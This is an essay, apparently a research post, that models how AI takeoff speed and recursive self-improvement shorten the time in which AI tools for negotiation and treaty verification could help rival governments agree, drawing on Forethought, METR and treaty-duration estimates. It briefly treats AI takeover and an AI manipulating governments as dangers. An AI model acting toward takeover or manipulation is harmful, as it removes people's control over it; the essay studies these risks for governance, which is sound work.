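# How AI takeoff speed limits the time for coordination tools to matter

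## The argument and the dates to compare

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. *Takeoff speed* is how long that period lasts. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting and risk since 2018, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that her default expectation is about twelve months, though she would much prefer ten or twenty years.

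One reason to want the longer period is to allow time for diplomacy. A government that thinks advanced AI is dangerous may still refuse to slow down unless its rivals agree to do the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and the most dangerous kinds of AI research. Because the two sides do not trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on *verification*, the methods one party uses to check that another is following the agreed rules.

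Agreements like this are hard to reach. Some researchers hope that AI could make them easier by helping rivals bargain, inspect one another and agree on what is coming. That hope depends on timing. AI good enough to help with a treaty may well appear before the AI that the treaty should prevent, but the interval could be short, and governments would have to do a great deal in that time.

### How AI could speed up its own development

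The most sudden takeoffs would come from a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid AI progress from AI systems improving AI software, without more or better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes the loop behind it. AI systems take over the work of an AI company's researchers and engineers, and find better training algorithms, data and ways to use a trained model. The company trains a new model with these improvements, the new model does this research better, and the cycle repeats. Software has shorter delays than any other part of the business. In early 2025, a company needed about three months to train a new leading model, while a new chip technology took many months to get through the factories and a new factory took years to build.

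The *speed-up factor*, s, is the number of years of AI progress, at a stated recent rate, that occur in one calendar year. At s = 1, progress continues at that rate, and at s = 10, a decade's worth of progress happens in one year.

Political decision-making may not speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, compares faster technology to a slowdown in everything that doesn't speed up with it, and imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A real acceleration would be far less even, but the thought experiment illustrates how people who think at their usual speed would have a tenth of the time to consider each development.

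### Three kinds of coordination tool

*Coordination tools* are AI systems that help parties negotiate, verify, forecast together or make commitments. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists tools for negotiation, treaty verification and forecasting among the applications that people should develop sooner. Each addresses a different reason why rivals fail to agree.

Negotiators often miss a deal that both sides would have accepted because neither side will reveal what it would give up. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a way to address this. Each party briefs its own AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediating system that can take in private information without passing it on. The mediator searches for terms that both parties would like, and each delegate returns with a proposal and an account of the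 trade-offs. For example, one government might accept a lower cap on the size of AI training runs if it had an extra year to comply, while the other cares about the cap but hardly about the extra year. Human envoys who hide these preferences might never find that deal.

Sometimes everyone likes the terms of an agreement but nobody trusts the others to keep them. Forethought sketches a confidential AI auditor that would let one organisation learn whether a rival complied without learning the rival's secrets. The two organisations jointly commission the auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether any training run since the last inspection exceeded the agreed cap. The auditor goes through the rival's records, asks for whatever seems to be missing, and sends both sides a report. The report gives its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether it met attempts to mislead it. The operator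 then deletes the records from the auditor's servers.

Disagreement about the future can block a deal too. A government that expects dangerous AI in two years and one that expects it in twenty will not accept the same restrictions. If both could consult a forecasting system whose track record each had examined, their expectations might move closer together. But that record would come from questions whose answers people can check, and the governments would have to trust the system about when dangerous AI will arrive, which nobody can check until it is too late.

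### The sequence of dates

Any of these tools can exist and still make no difference. For a tool to help prevent a danger, several things have to happen, normally in this order:

1. The tool works well enough for the job.
2. The institutions that matter use it.
3. The parties sign an agreement.
4. Somebody checks compliance, and the parties are in fact complying.
5. The dangerous capability, or the point of no return, arrives.

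The argument about takeoff speed compares the fifth date with the fourth. Public discussion tends to focus on the first, which is the easiest to announce but also the easiest to get wrong, because whether a tool "works" depends on the job. Forethought suggests trying automated negotiation on the office thermostat, but says in the same piece that the security needed for high-stakes bargaining does not exist yet, so a tool that can settle the thermostat setting has not reached the first date for negotiating a treaty.

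The fourth date depends on how quickly inspections can uncover a *breakout*, a secret advance by a party that has agreed to hold back. The *response window* is the time a complying party has to detect and answer a breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. Inspections that uncover a violation after this window has closed give no protection, so an agreement whose inspections are that slow has not properly reached the fourth date. Fast progress makes it harder to respond in time, because three months of undetected work at s = 10 achieves as much as thirty months at the old rate.

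The fifth date, the *point of no return*, is the date after which an agreement can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk it addresses. It may come well before the danger does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China promising that whichever of them first builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both have reason to sign while neither knows who will win, because most people value a guaranteed 20% of a very large prize more than a 20% chance at all of it. A country that already has superintelligence no longer has that reason. The point of no return for this agreement is therefore when the winner becomes clear, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

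### How long a head start lasts

Two quantities turn the sequence into arithmetic. The *head start*, G, is the interval by which usable coordination tools precede a specified dangerous capability, counted in years of progress at the recent rate. The *lead time*, L, is the calendar time from the decision to seek an agreement until its restrictions are followed and checked. When progress runs s times faster, a head start of G years lasts G/s calendar years. Coordination arrives in time only if

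G/s ≥ L.

The table shows how long an illustrative two-year head start would last at three takeoff speeds. It also shows the head start that an agreement with a one-year lead time would need.

| Speed-up factor s | How long a two-year head start lasts | Head start needed if L is one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 months | 3 years |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 10 years |

At the recent rate of progress, a one-year diplomatic effort finishes twelve months before the two-year head start runs out. If progress is three times as fast (s = 3), the effort finishes four months too late, and at s = 10 the head start lasts only about ten weeks. The break-even speed is the head start G divided by the time the effort takes, L. With G at two years and L at one, the agreement comes too late if the pace of progress more than doubles. If L is three years, it comes too late even without acceleration,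 so takeoff speed is not the reason it fails.

The right-hand column shows why it is hard to solve the problem just by building the tools earlier. With a tenfold speed-up, each extra month of lead time requires ten more months of head start.

### Which capability comes first, and for how long

If all AI capabilities speed up equally, a negotiation tool that would have arrived before a dangerous system still arrives first, but the world has less time to use it before the danger appears. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes problems of order from problems of time. In "uneven capability arrival", the helpful abilities come much later than the ability to automate AI research. In "inadequate time", the order may be good, but too little time remains to take advantage of it. He uses "sweet spot" for the period when AI can greatly improve our ability to handle the risk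 but cannot yet disempower humanity. One of his concerns is that we could pass through this period too quickly for it to matter.

Coordination tools may not become useful before takeoff. Carlsmith raises the possibility that helping with coordination takes less capable AI than helping with AI safety research, which would give these tools a longer head start. But Cotra expects AI to be weaker at tasks further from programming and machine-learning research, and she names negotiation as something it may not be good at when takeoff begins. Her evidence is modest, but she has at least observed that AI already helps her friends in technical research much more than it helps her, while Carlsmith offers a conjecture that he does not press. If she is right, G could be close to zero or negative, and the plan would then fail whatever the value of s. Deliberate effort might still bring the tools forward.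 Forethought argues that even a small boost to a useful application could make it arrive before the danger it addresses, and that people can often provide such a boost without anyone else's consent.

Cotra plans to turn AI labour towards defence and coordination once AI research is largely automated. She says this would need a window of at least six months or a year, as a rough minimum, and would not work if the passage to superintelligence took days or weeks. A two-year head start meets the six-month minimum as long as the speed-up is no more than fourfold.

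### What the formula hides

The formula treats s as constant, but s may well rise during a software intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks it about as likely as not that the software loop alone could sustain such acceleration if regulation and other human obstacles did not intervene. If s rises, the calculation has to add up each month's progress until the total reaches G. Suppose s begins at 1 and doubles every six months. A two-year head start then runs out after about eleven and a half months, less than half the 24 months that the initial speed would suggest. Officials who plan around the current pace will therefore tend to overestimate how much time they have.

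The formula also assumes that AI does not shorten the lead time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers some support for this, warning that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up dramatically. The main reply is that the same acceleration could also speed up coordination, because abundant AI labour could draft, bargain and inspect. L would then shrink along with G/s, and the outcome would depend on which shrinks more.

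Using a single danger date is another simplification. People could probably use AI to seize control of a country before AI could take over by itself, since they would bring their own power. An agreement aimed at preventing an AI takeover may therefore arrive in time for that but far too late to stop people from seizing control with AI. Anyone who applies the formula has to specify which danger they mean and use the G for that danger.

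Finally, the lead time in the formula starts on the day the tools become usable. In practice there is a delay, D, between that day and the day anyone decides to seek an agreement with them, so the condition should be G/s ≥ D + L. At s = 3, a two-year head start shrinks to eight months, and a government that takes six months to decide has two months left. At s = 10, the head start shrinks to 2.4 months and ends before that government has decided.

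Governments normally hesitate for a long time before making a deal. The commentator Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, recalls that the naval arms race continued for years after the First World War, even though it was ruinous for the countries involved. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need of more ships. The countries had reasons for a deal all along, but their political incentive to make one changed, and better bargaining software would have done little to speed up that change. Governments can also make D negative by opening talks before the tools exist, but any step that depends on a tool still has to wait for it.

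## Estimating how fast AI progress could become and what remains of a head start

How much a head start shrinks depends on the speed-up factor s. Nobody has yet seen AI research run without people, so researchers have to estimate s from models of the feedback loop and measurements of its early stages. The measurements became much more informative in 2026, because AI now does a good deal of the work at the companies that build it.

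Anthropic's staff spent 2023 to 2025 copying short pieces of code out of chatbots, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Coding agents then began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes entire files. Anthropic reports that the number of lines each engineer added to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Research needs good ideas, experiments and data as well as code, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. A model of the loop has to specify how these inputs combine.

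### Why progress could keep accelerating

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set out such a model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model starts when an AI company fully automates its research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They then hold the company's computing power, or *compute*, constant and let only the software improve.

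Two effects then pull against each other. Better software keeps enlarging the AI workforce, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Daniel Eth and Davidson had argued earlier in 2025 that the growing workforce could win this contest, and Davidson and Houlden's equation makes the condition exact:

dA/dt = k × (N^α × C^(1−α))^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, N the amount of research labour, C the compute available for experiments, and k a constant. The exponent α measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 because people or AIs working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. The last exponent contains β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

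Once AI does the research, N grows in proportion to A, while C stays where it is. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λα − β)

The time that software takes to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate. Each time A doubles, the doubling time therefore changes by a fixed factor:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

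Davidson and Houlden define the returns to software research as r = λα/β. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. At exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. One can also read r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

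At the median parameter values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), r is 1.2 and progress accelerates gently, with each doubling taking about 3% less time than the last. With the same λα, each doubling would take 14% less time than the last if r were 3.6, and 37% more if r were 0.4.

Software cannot improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden also lower r by a constant amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. Progress then slows, although it may still be much faster than today's.

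### Where the numbers come from

The forecast depends on four quantities. Davidson and Houlden give each of them a range.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

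To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden draw partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers estimated that full automation would make AI progress overall between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of that progress, the average implies that software progress would be ten times faster. When asked about each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the researchers gave answers that imply a factor of 28. The model's own equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8, partly because they expect weaker AI systems to have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

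These factors apply to software alone, so they overstate s. With compute frozen, an eightfold acceleration of software gives s = 4, and a two-year head start lasts six months. At the bottom of the range, software progress is twice as fast, which only makes up for the lack of compute growth, so s stays at 1.

Estimating r took more steps. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, found that the efficiency of training computer-vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer exploit ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because the returns will have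 worsened by the time AI automates research.

Each adjustment has a reason, but they first nearly triple the original figure and then cut it by 70%. The resulting median is close to 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown, so a slightly different judgement at any step could put it on the other side. The estimated 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows almost directly from the range chosen for r, since about 58% of that range (on the logarithmic scale used) is above 1.

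The returns to parallel labour have no say in whether progress accelerates once r is fixed. They determine how sharply the pace changes.

How much software can improve before it reaches its limits is the least certain of the four. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the AI that automates research takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. On these figures, people learn about ten thousand times as efficiently as the AI, so software should be able to improve by at least that much. They allow for an improvement of anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

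They then estimate how much better than humans AI could become at learning. The brain sees very little data for its size, spends most of its time on things irrelevant to AI research, and its size is limited by the skull. They multiply rough guesses for seven such factors and get between four and fourteen further powers of ten, then cut the top figure to ten in case they have counted some gains twice. Including the earlier gains, the total is six to sixteen powers of ten, or six to sixteen years of progress at the recent rate of about one power of ten per year.

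Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance that the software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They put the chance of three years of progress in only four months at about 40%. In that case, diplomats might have only four months to use tools that would otherwise have come three years before a danger.

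They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. The percentages also assume that a company has fully automated its research and that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks, so they are not the probability that such an explosion will happen. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, mainly because they use more optimistic values for that version. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, which makes it the more robust of the two results.

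### Limits, compute and data

Davidson and Houlden themselves raise the objection that their assumed limits are far above the efficiency gains seen so far. Even the low end of their range is a millionfold gain. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, a language model from 2019, improved a hundredfold in three years, and it found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than a single power of ten.

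If Erdil and Barnett are right, the software loop alone would produce about one year's worth of progress and then stall, leaving about one year of a two-year head start. Davidson and Houlden can reply, convincingly, that improvements of several powers of ten must be physically possible because humans already learn far more efficiently than AI does. The comparison is less convincing as evidence that AI researchers could find those improvements with a fixed stock of chips.

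Much of this dispute doesn't matter for coordination. Compressing ten years into one requires limits more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns that stay favourable almost until the end, but using up a two-year head start takes only two orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks most of the seven factors are unrealistic could still expect that much.

The argument about compute is more serious. Suppose a research project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Davidson and Houlden's equation has no such ceiling. At their median values, 1% more labour always makes up for 1% less compute, whatever the ratio of labour to compute. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the true elasticity is below 1, each addition to the AI workforce achieves less, and eventually compute alone limits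 the speed of research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

In reply, Davidson and Houlden point to interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would work only 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. Researchers with more time to think could run smaller experiments, choose them better and waste fewer of them on bugs. They add that software has kept improving even though experiments at the scale of the largest models have not become more plentiful, since those models have grown along with compute.

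The interviews covered only a tenfold cut in compute, so they are weak evidence about full automation, which would leave 900 times less compute for each hour of human-speed thought. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measuring the effect, though they admit this would be expensive. Until someone runs that experiment, a forecaster can reasonably believe either that compute will cap s at a low value or that it will hardly matter.

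Data could be another bottleneck. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate large numbers of problems, check its answers and train on the correct ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains why this may not work in fields where answers are hard to check, and suggests that AI may need new methods to learn from fewer examples.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not, because the loop depends only on AI being good at AI research. Negotiation looks like a broad capability. A narrow acceleration could therefore bring forward dangers that depend on programming ability, such as automated hacking, while tools for diplomacy improve at their usual pace. The head start G would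 shrink, and each year of it would also last less time. Dangers that require broad capabilities, however, such as an AI that manipulates governments, would not come sooner.

### Is it already happening?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

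1. How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Both have recently tripled each year, so they use 1.
2. How much AI capabilities rise as algorithms improve. They use 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many AI tests on one scale, for each 2.7-fold improvement.
3. How much research effort rises with each additional point on that index.

Nobody knows the third quantity. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself, which means each point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

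For comparison, engineers at Anthropic told the company that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate. Even if it is accurate, spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained from February 2025, it is a productivity increase of about 9% per point. They conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but add that the return per point has probably been rising.

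Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical the same month. His *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues put the requirement at less than twice as strong. The gap suggests that the available data barely constrain the answer. Two members of the Cunningham group, in a note published by METR (2026), call their own calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR, where Cunningham works, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses what AI systems can do.

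A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself may still leave too little time for coordination. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would produce one unit of software progress, and each unit leads to another 0.56, the strength implied by the 9% figure. Each round of gains is smaller than the last, so the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 units. Software would then improve more than twice as fast for as long as staff and chips kept growing. If AI progress as a whole sped up by that much, a two-year head start would last less than a year, too short for a one-year negotiation.

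Naam had other reasons for doubt, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises. He argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that progress needs exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each further unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating yet, but that now looks doubtful, at least for one company.

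In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa writes that a private version of the same report was less definite. He reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

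METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides the best evidence so far. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes these figures and reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

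At s = 1.9, a two-year head start lasts just under thirteen months, with a range of about nine to sixteen months across METR's confidence interval. Even if everyone began on the first day, a year of diplomacy would finish shortly before or after the danger arrived.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR reports no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, which bears on the dispute about compute. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential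 RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

The acceleration is also hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise steady progress. Estimates of the acceleration have risen as newer models were included, from about 1.5 in one of Anthropic's autumn safety reports to 1.7 in another and then 1.9 from METR. The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, so the acceleration could be limited to tasks of that kind.

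Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models probably don't explain METR's result, because METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when these models were already arriving. Its doubling comes on top of that earlier gain. Davidson and Houlden measure against 2020 to 2024, when progress was slower. METR's 1.9 would be larger on their scale, so combining it with a value of G requires expressing both in years of progress at the same baseline pace.

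The acceleration is larger than we would expect from the growth in code. In another note, METR (2026) calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it, they are about 2.8 times as productive overall. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, that would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.7, and AI progress as a whole by 1.3 if compute keeps growing as before. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. AI's help with ideas and experiments, which METR's calculation leaves out, may explain part of the extra acceleration, as may noise in the index.

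In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, a doubling of research productivity would be enough to sustain the loop if the newer model scored no more than about four and a half points above the older one. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and finishing individual tasks twelve times as fast does not speed up the company's research by the same factor.

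Anthropic now says in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met this threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

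Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz sees a somewhat under 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate its own research in 2027, and thinks some people are overreacting. These forecasters are mostly responding to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

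Prominent researchers had raised the alarm before it came out. In September 2026, more than twenty of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, published the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* An Israeli news report, Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* (2026) ("Millions of digital researchers"), relays their warning that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. They want governments to prepare contingency plans and require regular reporting from AI companies. Some of the signatories work at two rival AI companies, so the warning is harder to dismiss as an outsider's fear. It is still a judgement about what could happen, and it doesn't provide a better value for s.

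### When the pace keeps changing

All these figures average the pace over a year or so. If the pace is rising, a head start is worth much more at the beginning of takeoff than near the end.

An example comes from Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes an 18-month takeoff as part of a larger model of how long rivals can sustain a pause. A capability index, F, runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between those two points. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months, but with diminishing returns, so that the research it can support only doubles every year. With a constant share of compute going to research, his equation becomes

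dF/dt = c × 10^F × 2^(t/12)

where t is time in months and c sets the overall speed. Choosing c so that F reaches 1 after 18 months, and integrating, gives

1 − 10^(−F) = 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)

The first row of the table shows how long each quarter of the index takes, calculated by setting F to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in turn. The other two rows each change one assumption.

| Path | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
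|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's path, 18 months | 11.0 months | 4.1 months | 1.9 months | 1.0 month |
| Lower starting pace, 36 months | 25.7 months | 6.2 months | 2.7 months | 1.4 months |
| No gain in research productivity, 18 months | 6.5 months | 4.7 months | 3.7 months | 3.1 months |

As Gan says, this path is a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the tenfold gain in productivity is an assumption. The index is also somewhat arbitrary. Each quarter is a period in which research becomes 1.8 times as productive, and nobody knows how many quarters separate the arrival of a useful negotiation tool from that of a particular danger.

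Still, suppose the separation is one quarter of the capability index. If the tool becomes usable at the start of takeoff, governments have eleven months before the danger arrives, but the same separation gives them only one month if the tool becomes usable three quarters of the way through.

In the second row, the slower takeoff adds 18 months, but nearly 15 of them fall in the first quarter, and the last quarter grows by less than two weeks. In the third row, where AI no longer improves AI research, the first quarter is only about twice as long as the last. Most of the imbalance in Gan's scenario therefore comes from that feedback loop, whose strength is disputed.

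In Davidson and Houlden's median case, by contrast, the pace jumps at full automation, rises a little further and later declines. Time would then run short immediately after the jump, and a tool that arrived late would lose less by being late. If AI took over research gradually, progress would look more like Gan's path. The events of 2026 seem to fit a gradual takeover better than a sudden jump, though one year of partly redacted data from one company can hardly settle the question.

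On a path like Gan's, early delays do the most harm. Suppose a tool is usable from the first day and the danger arrives seventeen months later, at F = 0.75. An agreement that takes a year to put in place can succeed if governments start within five months. If they wait until the index has passed its first quarter, they have six months left, half the time they need.

In Gan's scenario, the first quarter takes eleven months and the remaining three take seven months in total. An official who had seen only the first quarter might expect the remaining three to take 33 months.

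## Estimating how long an agreement takes to negotiate

The examples so far have assumed a lead time L of one year, or occasionally three. Past treaties provide some evidence of how long negotiations actually take.

Oliver Guest, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, used that evidence in 2023 to forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to AI training. Under the agreement he had in mind, both countries would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI that does not do what people intend. They would judge a run's danger by proxies such as its size, and verify compliance through inspectors and mechanisms built into AI chips. They would try to keep those chips out of countries that had not joined.

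Guest used reference-class forecasting, which starts from the average for similar past cases and adjusts it for what is different this time. No past agreement closely resembles this one, so he chose five groups of past cases that each resemble it in some way and gave each group a weight.

### Five groups of past agreements

| Group | Weight | Mean time in years | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
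| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Security agreements among these that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.54 |

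The weighted average is about four and a half years, but the safeguards agreements raise it considerably. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must each make one of these agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that its inspectors can check that they are not building any. The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute two fifths of the average. The other four contributions add up to 2.66, and dividing that by their combined weight of 0.8 gives an average of 3.3 years.

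There are two good reasons to leave out the safeguards agreements. A country negotiating with an inspection agency is not bargaining with a rival, and it may feel no urgency if it never meant to build a bomb. Guest also had to time these agreements differently. He times the two nuclear arms control groups from the start of formal talks to signature, but safeguards agreements from the day a country joined the treaty to the day its agreement came into force, which includes any delay before the talks and any wait for ratification.

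However, the safeguards agreements are the only group devoted entirely to inspections, and an AI agreement would need a lot of inspection. 3.3 years seems the better estimate of how long the bargaining alone would take, but the safeguards record suggests that arranging compliance checks can take much longer.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of groups might suggest. The second group contains only three agreements: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and SALT I, the first limit on the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons. SALT I is also in the first group. The fifth group is part of the fourth, and both use data on 168 negotiations from *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), so half the total weight depends on one dataset. Guest points out that the overlap makes the groups look more consistent than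 they are.

In Simonelli's data, security agreements took longer to negotiate when an international organisation proposed them than when a government did, although the reverse was true for other subjects. This is a modest argument for starting with the US and Chinese governments rather than the United Nations.

### Adjusting the average to AI

Guest counts from what he calls a risk awareness moment, the point after which the people who matter are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. He forecasts that reaching a signed agreement would take about four years from that moment, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. The forecast applies to cases where alarm has spread among both policymakers and the public, and the two countries respond by trying to reach an agreement.

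The main reason to expect negotiations to take less time than the historical average is that leaders who believe AI could cause a catastrophe should be in more of a hurry than the negotiators of most past treaties. Guest also allows that advance preparation and new technology, such as language models that identify attractive compromises, could speed up negotiations. But they could take longer because AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Frightened governments might also delay on purpose until they know more about which restrictions would work. Guest's estimate also includes time before formal talks begin, although he expects that to add only months.

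Together, these adjustments lower the estimate by only half a year. The same reduction would bring a starting estimate of 3.3 years to a little under three.

The interval is less trustworthy than the central estimate. Guest imagines a roughly lognormal distribution, in which taking half as long as expected is as likely as taking twice as long. Taken literally, his figures imply about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a signed agreement within a year. He bases them on five overlapping groups and a series of personal judgements, which can't justify that much confidence.

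A follow-up forecast later in 2023 initially estimated a much shorter time, with governments reaching an agreement within one to two years of the risk awareness moment, especially if they first agreed in principle and sorted out the details later. It nevertheless used Guest's four years for the rest of the forecast, because Guest had studied the question more thoroughly. That choice is reasonable, but it means the second forecast provides no independent support for the first.

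The difference matters a great deal once progress accelerates. At s = 1.9, the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, a four-year negotiation spans 7.6 years' worth of AI progress at the earlier rate, while one lasting one to two years spans 1.9 to 3.8. A two-year head start is far too short for a four-year negotiation and barely long enough for a one-year negotiation, even if the agreement takes effect immediately.

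### Negotiations that never finished

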